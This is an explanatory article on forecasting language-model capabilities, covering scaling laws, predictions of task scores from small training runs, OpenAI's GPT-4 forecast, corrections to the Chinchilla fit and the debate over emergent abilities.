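# Forecasting AI capabilities before release: evaluating trends instead of single results

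## What a capability forecast is and why one test result is not enough

A capability forecast estimates what an artificial intelligence (AI) model will be able to do at some point after the latest test of it or its predecessors. The model may still be improving, or it may not exist yet. Forecasts build on capability evaluations, in which testers give a model tasks and record how well it does them. AI developers use evaluations to decide, among other things, whether a new model needs stronger safeguards before release. But a single evaluation measures one model at one time. Developers and regulators often need to know what models will be able to do later, because safeguards take time to build and the next model may be only months away.

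### How developers train and test a language model

Most of these forecasts concern large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, to predict what comes next in a stretch of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of general-purpose AI, describes the stages in which developers set these weights. In pre-training, the model works through billions or trillions of examples, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the predictions slightly each time. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer trains this base model further, on worked examples or by rewarding good outputs, until it does the jobs the developer wants. Inference is the use of the model after training. Many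 recent models write out intermediate reasoning during inference before they answer, which takes more computation but lets them solve harder problems.

Loss measures how well the training is going. A model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token that could follow. The loss over a text of N tokens is the average of a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came:

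loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(actual next token)

A model's loss is 0.69 if it always gives the right token a probability of one half, and 2.30 if it always gives it a probability of one tenth. Some developers instead track perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so the same two models have perplexities of 2 and 10. Lower is better on both measures. But people care about downstream tasks, such as answering a medical question or repairing a program, and the loss averages over so much text that it carries little information about any one task.

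Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Raw compute is hard to compare between developers who use different methods. Effective compute adjusts for this. Suppose a new training method reaches a given loss with half the calculation. A run of 10²⁵ operations with the new method then has an effective compute of 2 × 10²⁵ old-method operations. Some companies' safety policies use the term more loosely, for anything that makes models more capable, as Barnett and Thiergart (2024) note in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. A scale generation is a step to a new model with several times more effective compute than the one before.

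A benchmark is a standardised test that researchers give to many models so that they can compare the scores. The score is often a success rate, the share of attempts or questions that the model gets right. A high score does not show how useful the model is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which tests often seem to overstate practical usefulness because they leave out much of the complexity of real work.

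Scores also depend on elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform at its best through prompts, tools, extra training or more attempts. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a deliberately simple scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and organises its attempts). The model solved about 33% of the software repair tasks in SWE-Bench Verified, compared with 62.2% when it used the best public scaffold.

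Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, puts all this into one line of bookkeeping. In simplified form a score is

Y = h(θ; p, r, j) + ε

where θ is the model's underlying ability, h the particular version of the benchmark, p the prompting or agent setup, r the calculation allowed at inference, j the scoring procedure and ε random error. When Y rises from one model to the next, θ has risen only if the other terms held still, or if someone has corrected for the changes.

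### A snapshot and a trend

A snapshot evaluation is a test result for one model at one time, with no claim about later models. A capability trend is a series of comparable results across models, plotted against compute, date or general capability.

In a hypothetical example, a model completes a difficult task in 2% of attempts. Evaluators who run the task twenty times have a two-in-three chance of seeing no successes (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67). They see none and report that the model cannot do the task. Several hundred attempts would have produced a handful of successes, but many readers would still have taken 2% to mean "no". The next, larger model completes the same task in 70% of attempts. Although the first report contained no error, it misled anyone who used it to plan for the following year.

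The model before these two succeeded in 0.02% of attempts. The three success rates, 0.02%, 2% and 70%, look like two near-zero results followed by a sudden jump. But the odds of success were roughly 1 to 5,000, 1 to 49 and 7 to 3, which is an increase by a factor of a little over a hundred at each step. An evaluator who had the first two results and assumed the odds would keep multiplying at the same rate would have forecast a success rate of about two thirds for the third model. That assumption might have been false, and measuring a rate of 0.02% takes thousands of attempts. Still, the evidence for the change was in how often the earlier models failed, and a report that calls them "unable" discards it.

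### Predictable loss, unpredictable abilities

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, describes the real case closest to this example. The paper brings together findings that many researchers knew separately and presents them as a paradox. When developers add compute, data and parameters in the right proportions, loss falls so smoothly that a fitted formula, called a scaling law, describes it over several orders of magnitude, but specific abilities do not follow such a regular pattern.

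Their clearest example is three-digit addition by GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which came in several sizes. Every version with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right, while the 13-billion version got 8% and the 175-billion version got 80%. DeepMind's Gopher showed a similar pattern on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of language understanding on which guessing earns 25%. It scored below 30% at all sizes under 6 billion parameters and 60% at 280 billion. In a family of Google models that write short programs, the share of generated programs that solved a given problem rose from 6% to 13% when the model doubled in size, after rising very little over the previous hundredfold increase in size.

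A model's loss can improve smoothly while individual abilities appear abruptly, because the loss is an average over all text and any one task is a tiny part of what a model might write. Performance on that task can change quickly while the average barely moves. Ganguli and colleagues compare the loss to a seasonal average and a single ability to one day's weather. The smooth trend made large models a safer investment, since developers could roughly estimate how much a bigger budget would improve general performance. But they could not use it to predict which new abilities, including harmful ones, would come with that improvement.

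In the experience of Ganguli and colleagues, abrupt jumps were not rare, but they occurred in only a minority of tasks. The researchers asked whether any leading indicators precede these jumps. The 8% success rate at 13 billion parameters in their addition data may be one, since occasional success came before dependable success. But a trend exists only for abilities that somebody thought to measure, and because language models accept any input, an ability can go unnoticed until somebody asks for it.

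### The four choices behind every forecast

Anyone who extends a trend has to choose a horizontal axis, a vertical axis, a curve and a distance.

The horizontal axis is usually compute, release date or general capability. Compute is the most plausible cause of the three, and developers know how much they will use before a training run starts, but outsiders usually do not. Of the 62 AI systems Costa assembled, only seven had both a published estimate of training compute and a time horizon (the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time). Compute was missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every closed 2026 release in the sample. Training compute also explains less of a model's ability than it used to, because more of the gains now come from post-training and inference.

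Release date is always public, and it is a proxy for the combined effect of more chips, better algorithms and better data. But time itself does not make models better, so a trend line based on release dates would keep rising even if spending on chips stalled.

General capability usually enters as a middle step. Pimpale and colleagues first fit a straight line from release date to a general measure z, and then an S-shaped curve from z to the benchmark score:

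z = c × date + d

score = σ(e × z + f), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here c, d, e and f are constants fitted to the data, while the e in the definition of σ is the usual mathematical constant. They tried two versions of z. One is a single number derived statistically from scores on many benchmarks. The other is the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two models' answers. To compare methods, they ran backtests on 38 models, fitting each method to earlier releases and testing it on later ones. For the best models of each period, predicting the score directly from the date gave a typical error of 12.5 percentage points, and predicting it directly from compute gave 11.9. Using the date to predict z, and then z to predict the score, gave an error of 8.2 points with the benchmark-based measure and 9.5 with Elo. Both two-step methods were more accurate than the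 direct ones, although few data points are at the frontier and differences of this size are noisy. For their actual forecasts they used date and Elo, largely because those figures exist for nearly all leading models.

The vertical axis can be loss, a benchmark score, a success rate on one task, the length of task a model can handle, or a capability index that combines many benchmarks into one number. Loss is the smoothest measure but the furthest from anything a policymaker would ask about. Scores and success rates are easier to interpret, but they stop at 100%, so a flattening line may mean only that the test has become too easy. Task length has no ceiling. An index can span many generations of tests, but its units depend on the statistical model behind it, so a one-point gain near the bottom of the scale may not be the same amount of improvement as a one-point gain near the top.

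The choice of curve matters much more when extrapolating beyond the data than when describing the data itself. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, had fitted an exponential to the time horizons of leading models and found a doubling about every seven months since 2019. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's figures for fifteen leading models. The S-curve fit the points much more closely, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340 for the exponential, though the comparison is not quite fair because METR had fitted the logarithm of the horizon. The S-curve was steepest on 6 June 2025. A curve of that form levels off at twice its height at the steepest point, so it allows at most one more doubling after that date.

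METR's exponential, by contrast, multiplies the time horizon by about 380 over any five years. Ge and colleagues meant their S-curve to show how fragile such extrapolations are, not to serve as a forecast. The two curves do show this, since they fit the same past data but lead to very different futures. Nine months later, METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), described the abilities that matter for AI research as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure, which is evidence against an early plateau.

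A trend can change during the period a forecast covers. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) extends a capability index for the best models three years ahead and forecasts a gain of 1.8 units, double the improvement between OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5. The forecast comes with the caveat that it ignores whatever drives the trend, and that the trend could slow down, or speed up if AI systems take over part of AI research. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, Epoch AI found that progress on several measures had sped up around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, so a line fitted to earlier data would have underestimated later progress.

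How far a forecast has to reach also depends on how different the next model is from earlier ones. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) covers several ways of predicting a model's ability from its transcripts on tests that have become too easy. For all but one, the error grew as the target model got further ahead of the strongest model used for calibration. The exception, in which judges compared transcripts in pairs, was still less accurate on reasoning models than on others.

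Even so, a trend can be more reliable than the individual results behind it. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Individual horizons were much less certain, and a plausible systematic error in the human times would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If horizons double every seven months, an error of that size moves the date at which models reach any given task length by a little over eight months.

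### Three situations in which developers forecast

What a forecaster has to work with depends on where the model is in its life.

Before training, the forecaster has no model to test, only the plan for the run and the results of earlier models. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from an industry body of AI developers, assessment teams pick out the runs that need close attention by looking at the expected compute, major changes in architecture or algorithms, and whether the model will join the company's most capable product line. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that anyone can reliably forecast specific abilities at this stage. The standard approach assumes that an easier precursor ability will appear first, leaving enough time to act (a "safety buffer"), but in their view nothing guarantees the order or the gap. They also explain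 that trying to forecast matters because, if a model is dangerous because of what it might do on its own, training it and using it inside the company are already risky, and a test at the end comes too late.

Developers can test intermediate versions of a model during training. The Frontier Model Forum describes continuously monitoring perplexity and benchmark scores, and looking more closely when they depart sharply from the pattern of earlier models. Some developers also give partial credit on hard tasks, so they can see progress before a model fully completes one. These results need careful interpretation, because a partly trained model that has not been through post-training may do badly on a benchmark for reasons that further training will soon remove.

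A finished model can still improve as users and developers find better prompts, build better tools and train it further. Barnett and Thiergart cite a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error in software. When a project called Naptime put the same model in a better scaffold, the model exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them with several. The original 5% was a sound lower bound but a very poor guide to what the model could do. A forecast for a finished model should therefore estimate the gap between its score on test day and the best result anyone will get from the same weights while people can still use them.

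## Predicting a large model's scores from small training runs

Before a large training run, a developer can cheaply train much smaller versions of the planned model. If their results follow a regular pattern, the developer can extend it to the planned size. Developers usually train a series of small models with the same methods and data, then fit a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of text it trained on. They also fit an S-shaped curve that predicts a task score from the loss. To forecast the large model's score, they put its planned size and amount of training text into the formula, and the resulting loss into the curve. The formula has proved much more dependable than the curve.

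### From size and data to loss

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that loss falls as a power law in model size, data and compute, with some trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. Under a power law, every tenfold increase in compute shrinks the loss by the same fraction, so the results form a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. A model's shape, meaning the number and width of its layers, made very little difference within a wide range, which helps explain why results from a small model can predict those of a large one with a different shape.

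Most later work uses the formula from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss at the end of pre-training, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because even a perfect model could not always predict a writer's next word. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model being too small, and B/D^b is the extra loss from training it on too little text. The constants A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink. Adding data does little when the model is much too small, as does adding parameters when it was trained on too little text. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, treats such a law as a local empirical model, not a universal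 theorem, since different experiments produce different slopes.

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, with 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They then chose the five constants (E, A, B, a and b) that brought the predicted losses closest to the observed ones. They measured closeness with the Huber loss, which penalises large errors less heavily than squaring them would, so a few unusual runs have less influence on the fitted curve.

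Because training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, a developer can also use the formula to look for the N and D with the lowest predicted loss for a fixed amount of compute. Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that parameters should grow much faster than data, but Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the two should grow at the same rate, and trained the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla accordingly. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), the earlier advice left a generation of language models with too little training data. Later researchers traced the disagreement to details such as how each team counted parameters and whether it adjusted the training settings for each model size. Those details have the largest effect on small models, which forecasters rely on.

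### From loss to a task score

For the next step, the developer gives each small model the test of interest and plots its score against its loss. A common choice of curve is

score = g + h / (1 + e^(s(L − M)))

where g is the score from guessing, h is the most that a model can add to it, M is the loss at which the model is halfway between the two, and s is the steepness of the climb. When the loss is far above M the score stays near g, and when the loss is far below M it levels off near g + h.

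The loss in this step can be measured on the correct answers to the test questions instead of on general text. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta forecast the multiple-choice scores of its Llama 3 models this way, first predicting that loss and then using an S-curve to turn it into a score. This loss is more closely related to the task, but the method works only when each question has a known answer whose probability the developer can measure.

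Fitting an S-curve requires data from the part where it bends. If every small model performs at chance, the scores contain almost no information about M or s, and a curve that rises soon fits them as well as one that rises much later. The method is therefore weakest for tasks on which scores jump suddenly from one model generation to the next.

### What OpenAI predicted for GPT-4

The best-known forecast of a large run from small ones is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after the GPT-4 run began, and without using any of its partial results, OpenAI made a highly accurate prediction of the model's final loss on the company's internal code, which was not in the training data. To make the prediction, OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

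OpenAI also predicted coding ability, using models with at most one thousandth of the compute. The test was HumanEval, in which a model writes short Python functions. OpenAI skipped the loss and fitted scores directly to compute C:

−(average of ln pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

The pass rate is the success rate on one problem, and α and k are positive constants. The logarithm gives an improvement from 1% to 2% the same weight as one from 40% to 80%, so progress on hard problems is visible while success is still rare.

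Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI registered predictions of its scores using only information from before the run. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The published graph covers the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. Predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

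This was a real forecast across a very large gap in compute, but for a favourable set of problems. Very low pass rates are difficult or impossible to measure, so OpenAI fitted the trend only to problems that every model in the fit could solve at least once, given enough attempts. The result therefore shows that occasional success in small models can predict a large model's success rate, but it is not evidence about problems the small models never solved. OpenAI also withheld GPT-4's size, training compute and data, so outsiders cannot repeat the analysis.

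The report gives a different task, Hindsight Neglect, as an example of an ability that remains hard to predict. The task comes from a competition for tests on which larger models do worse. Accuracy had fallen as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI had not registered a forecast for this task, but anyone who extended the earlier results would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

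### How a small error grows with distance

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of Hoffmann and colleagues' training runs from a published graph and fitted the formula again. They found that the original constants were wrong. The program that searched for them had stopped too early, as one of the original paper's lead authors later confirmed. There are therefore two versions of the formula for largely the same runs:

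original: L = 1.6934 + 406.4/N^0.3392 + 410.7/D^0.2849

refit: L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

For a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, well inside the range of the experiments, the original gives 1.6934 + 0.3599 + 0.4773, and the refit gives 1.8172 + 0.3572 + 0.3557. Both totals are about 2.53, and they differ by only 0.0005. The original's floor is 0.12 lower and its data term is 0.12 higher, so the two differences nearly cancel at this size. As the training data grows, the data term shrinks while the floor stays constant, so the gap between the predictions grows.

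The table extends both versions to larger models, keeping the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. The last two columns show scores on an imaginary four-choice test, calculated from the losses using an S-curve with g = 0.25, h = 0.75, M = 1.95 and s = 10.

| Parameters / tokens | Compute, first row = 1 | Loss, original | Loss, refit | Gap | Score, original | Score, refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
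| 1 billion / 20 billion | 1 | 2.531 | 2.530 | 0.0005 | 25% | 25% |
| 10 billion / 200 billion | 100 | 2.106 | 2.131 | 0.025 | 38% | 36% |
| 70 billion / 1.4 trillion | 4,900 | 1.921 | 1.974 | 0.053 | 68% | 58% |
| 1 trillion / 20 trillion | 1,000,000 | 1.795 | 1.878 | 0.083 | 87% | 75% |

In the last row, the original predicts a loss of 1.795, which no amount of compute could reach under the refit because the refit's floor is 1.817. The 0.053 gap in loss becomes a 10-point gap in score because the model is then on the steep part of the S-curve.

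The refit is clearly better, and a developer who checked the fit carefully would have chosen it. But even the refit's floor has a standard error of 0.03, which is worth between five and six points near the middle of the imaginary test. Rounding can cause an equally large error. Hoffmann and colleagues published the data exponent as 0.28 instead of 0.2849, which raises the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens and adds roughly 0.04 to the predicted loss.

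The problem remains even with a better search program. Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, used the corrected procedure to fit the same formula to the same family of runs. The formula described the full set well, but its predictions for the largest runs got worse when they fitted it only to runs that used at most a fiftieth of the compute. Larger gaps made the predictions worse still. Li and Maddison replaced the formula with a simplified simulation of training that also accounts for batch size, the amount of text the model processes between adjustments to its weights. In their own experiments, with models of up to 2 billion parameters, the simulation predicted losses better than the older formula at up to 1,000 times the compute of the fitted runs.

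Lourie, Cho and colleagues studied how small the small runs can be. They fitted laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested them on models with 268 million. The results depended mainly on hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the size of each adjustment to the weights. With 4 combinations of settings at each model size, no scaling law was visible. With 64, the law was clear but extrapolated poorly, and it became accurate only with 256. Small models are much more sensitive to these settings than large ones. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen combinations came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

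Such a search is practical because tiny models take so little compute. One run with 1 billion parameters uses as much as 1,024 runs with 34 million, or 65,536 runs with 4 million. But careful tuning did not make long extrapolations reliable. When Lourie and colleagues estimated the law repeatedly from separate samples of runs, the curves agreed near the data, but their floors varied widely. This affected a comparison between two ways of arranging a model's layers. The second design appeared to overtake the first at sizes beyond those tested if each had its own floor, but not if they shared one. The researchers advise trusting the law near the data, but not choosing between designs by their predicted final losses.

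### How often task scores follow the curve

All of this concerns loss, which changes more regularly than scores on individual tasks. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) sorted 46 tasks from an earlier study by how scores changed as loss fell. Only 18, or 39%, improved smoothly enough to lie close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, showed no trend, were too noisy, or stayed flat before climbing steeply. These were well-known tests, not ones the researchers had picked for being hard to predict.

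Even the tidy trends depended on which text was used to measure loss. To compare models trained on different text, a researcher has to measure their loss on some shared text, and there is no obvious choice. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, models trained on two different collections of web text lay on the same curve when the shared text came from one of those collections. When the shared text was computer code, one collection looked much better than the other. On a reading test called CoQA, changing the shared text reversed which collection looked better.

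Lourie, Hu and Cho also compared ten tasks that appeared in two studies, and the trends differed between the studies for three of them. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in one study but rose steadily in the other. The studies differed in details such as the number of answer choices. BoolQ showed no trend in one study, apparently because that study's models covered too narrow a range of losses.

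The 39% figure is the share of tasks with a simple shape in one collection of models. It is not a success rate for forecasts, since nobody was predicting a larger model's score. Some tasks in the flat-then-steep group would fit an S-curve well once the rise had begun, but a forecaster has to decide which kind of task it is before then. The finding is good evidence that forecasters should not assume a task is the simple kind.

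Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, reached a more optimistic conclusion with a more controlled experiment. They trained 130 models with a single recipe and tested them on twelve popular benchmarks. Like OpenAI, they left out the loss and fitted scores directly to compute:

−ln Q = A / C^a

Q is the score, rescaled so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect result as 1. Suppose a model scores 30% on a test where guessing scores 0%, and a model with ten times the compute scores 45%. The formula then predicts 59% for the next tenfold increase and 70% for the one after that. The formula produces an S-shaped curve with only two constants, so it is easier to fit to small runs than a curve with four or five.

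The formula, with constants fitted to runs of between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 6 × 10²¹ operations, predicted the scores of runs up to 6.7 times larger with an average error of 2.0 percentage points. The error ranged from 0.5 points on SciQ (science questions) to 5.6 on GSM8K (school mathematics problems). Versions with more terms also covered different ratios of data to parameters, with an average error of 1.8 points on runs outside the fit. They covered repeated attempts at coding problems as well, with an error of 2.8 points.

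In a separate comparison, the direct method had an average error of 1.5 points, while predicting the loss first gave an error of 4.4 points with a straight line and 4.7 with an S-curve. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the larger errors to mistakes in the predicted loss, which carry over into the second step and can be magnified there. Pimpale and colleagues' two-step forecasts beat their direct ones, but they were comparing released models from many developers, whose methods differ so much that compute alone predicts scores poorly. Apple's models shared one recipe, so compute already contained most of the information and a middle step mainly added error.

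The Apple result is strong evidence for short-range forecasts. Its factor of 6.7 is about one scale generation, while OpenAI's coding forecast covered a factor of 1,000. The researchers also fitted only runs that scored at least 5 points above guessing, and they found that fits became brittle below an amount of compute that varied by task. When they trained models on general web text alone, the trends for general question answering still held, but scores on code and mathematics fell to the level of guessing.

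Test conditions can also shift the curve. Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, added prompt length to the formula because models often do better when the prompt includes more worked examples. They fitted the formula to twelve variants of two Llama 2 models and tested it on three tasks for each of five other models. Thirteen of the fifteen predictions were off by less than 7 points, but one small Google model scored 26 points above its prediction on common-sense reasoning.

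### Looking past the average loss

Two models can have the same average loss but very different strengths. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a small neural network to forecast a model's test scores, instead of choosing a formula. Its inputs are the model's scores so far, the amount of compute used between them, and the probabilities the model assigns to 256,000 separate tokens. They trained the network on 144 public training runs, each with results on 66 tasks.

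For each new run, the network used the scores from the first 20% of training to predict those from the remaining 80%. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the standard S-curve, even though the researchers gave the S-curve the true future loss, which a real forecaster would also have to predict. The network's uncertainty estimates were also reasonable, as its 80% ranges contained the true score 77.6% of the time. On model families that differed from the training examples in data, size and architecture, the S-curve's errors were about four times larger than on familiar ones, and the network's lead grew.

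These errors are low partly because most of the models were small and their scores did not vary much. On MMLU, always predicting the average score of the training examples gives an error of 3.9 points, compared with 3.6 for the S-curve and 2.0 for the network. The method also needs data from the first fifth of the run it is forecasting, so developers can use it to get warnings during training but not to decide whether to start the run.

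Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, feed each model an expert's worked solution. At each token, they record the probability the model gave the expert's next token, how highly it ranked that token and how uncertain its prediction was. A model that cannot yet solve a problem may still give the right next token a high probability, so these measurements change gradually even while the test score is stuck at zero. The model also does not have to generate any answers.

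They first used these measurements to rank 18 reasoning models on each of six difficult benchmarks, without using scores from that benchmark. The rank correlation with the true order was 0.81, where 1 is a perfect match. Loss on general web text gave a correlation of only 0.36, and the best single measurement gave only 0.54. In a second experiment, they used models with 4 million to 90 million parameters to predict which of 25 collections of training text would produce the best 1-billion-parameter model. This took about one ten-thousandth of the compute that direct testing needed for the same accuracy.

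A correct ranking is enough for choosing training data, but a decision about safeguards usually depends on how capable a model will be. In the third experiment, which is closer to that problem, Patel and colleagues used early results from a training run to predict test scores at up to 18 times the compute, with about half the error of existing methods. The approach still requires good solutions written by somebody, which will be hard to get for dangerous tasks that no expert has completed.

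### Abilities added after pre-training

Every method above predicts the results of pre-training, or of a training recipe that stays the same. This was less of a restriction in 2023. OpenAI found that the GPT-4 base model did as well on average on multiple-choice exams as the post-trained version, so a forecast of the base model's exam results was also a fair forecast of the product's.

Reasoning models changed the relationship between pre-training loss and general capability. Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws and now Anthropic's chief scientist, published a comparison of the two on 4 December 2026. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives the figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost identical losses of about 0.904, 0.904 and 0.902, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on a capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, but scores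 only 137. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly the same loss, while their scores rise from 130 to 133 to 140. Kaplan's explanation is that large-scale reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful outputs, can greatly improve its abilities without changing its pre-training loss.

A perfect forecast of o3's pre-training loss would thus have missed the 22-point improvement over GPT-4o. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and concludes that almost all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning. That comparison agrees with Kaplan's figures, though a change in how the models divide text into tokens may distort it slightly.

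Pre-training has since become more important again. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports a loss on the company's internal code of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models. Groundbreaking results in mathematics began with a model at about 0.76. Pachocki writes that it was not at all clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at those values. OpenAI also does not know the lowest achievable loss on this code, so it cannot tell how much improvement remains. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, but he does not know what they will be and warns that OpenAI may not be testing for them today.

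## Why scores can jump from one model generation to the next

Some test scores stay flat across several model sizes and then climb steeply. These scores are the hardest to forecast because extending a flat line predicts no change. Researchers call the abilities behind them emergent, and have disagreed since 2022 about whether the abilities themselves jump or the scoring method only makes them appear to. If the scoring method is responsible, measuring the smaller models better might have given warning of the climb.

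### Flat scores and then a climb

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) define an ability as emergent if smaller models do not have it and larger models do. On a graph of score against model size, the score stays near chance up to some size and then rises well above chance. The researchers write that such an ability could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the results of smaller models.

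Wei and colleagues collected dozens of examples, several of them from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests contributed by many researchers. On its arithmetic problems, GPT-3 scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then its scores rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations. Scores for LaMDA, a Google model, rose sharply on the same problems at about 10²³. The amount of compute at which scores jump therefore depends on the model family as well as the task. On 14 other BIG-Bench tasks, Google's PaLM scored above chance with 62 billion parameters, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data and differences in architecture as possible reasons.

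GPT-3's developers misjudged why it failed Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance, and they suspected its architecture or training objective and proposed training a model of a different design. PaLM later beat chance with the same general design and about eight times GPT-3's compute.

Wei and colleagues also measured the loss on the correct answers for six of the BIG-Bench tasks. The loss improved with model size even while the scores stayed near chance, so the smaller models were making progress that the scores did not reflect. But the researchers could not tell from the loss at what size the scores would start to rise.

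### How all-or-nothing scoring creates a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the choice of metric can produce the jump by itself. Suppose a model has to write an answer of L tokens, and the evaluator counts the answer only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and errors are independent of one another, then

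chance that the whole answer is right = p^L

The table gives the results for an answer of ten tokens.

| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

From the second row to the fourth, single-token accuracy rises by 15 points, while the score for whole answers rises by 49. The model in the first row would probably score zero on a test of 200 questions.

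Taking logarithms removes the jump. The negative logarithm of p is the loss per token, so

−ln(chance that the whole answer is right) = L × loss per token

If the loss follows a power law, the left-hand side does too. OpenAI fitted this form to GPT-4's coding results. A whole-answer score can therefore be quite predictable, as long as the small models succeed often enough to measure.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested their explanation on GPT-3 models of several sizes, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. When they counted only fully correct answers, scores on the longer answers jumped. They then scored the same outputs by edit distance, the number of tokens you would have to add, delete or change to correct the answer. On that measure the models improved steadily with size. Testing with many more questions showed that even the smallest models beat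 chance on the original measure.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (2023) shows that a change of metric can create a jump where nobody had reported one. The researchers trained models to recognise handwritten characters, and accuracy on single images rose smoothly with model size. When they counted a success only if a model labelled several images in a row correctly, an ability seemed to emerge suddenly.

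In BIG-Bench, two of 39 metrics accounted for more than 92% of the abilities that Wei had listed as emergent. One gives credit only for an exact match with the correct answer, and the other only if the model's top choice is the right option. This suggests that the metrics produce the jumps but doesn't prove it, because if these two metrics were used to score most of the tasks, they would also show most of the jumps, whatever the cause.

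The formula is an approximation, since errors in real answers are not independent. It also leaves some of the best-known jumps partly unexplained. On three-digit addition, GPT-3's success rate went from under 1% to 8% to 80% as the model grew. If each answer had three independent digits, the accuracy per digit would be under 22%, then 43%, then 93%. This rise is less steep, but accuracy still more than doubles in the last step. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo write that language models may have emergent abilities, and that their claim covers only some of the reported cases.

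### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast

Many of the jumps occurred on multiple-choice tests, where the answer may be a single letter, so multiplying probabilities over many tokens cannot explain them. According to the 2023 paper, these jumps occur because a model earns a point only when it gives the right option a higher probability than any other. It can therefore raise that probability from 10% to 30% without earning the point.

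The Brier score avoids this cut-off. It is the sum of the squared differences between the probability the model gave each option and the ideal value (1 for the right option, 0 for the others), so lower is better. When Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo rescored LaMDA this way, its jumps disappeared.

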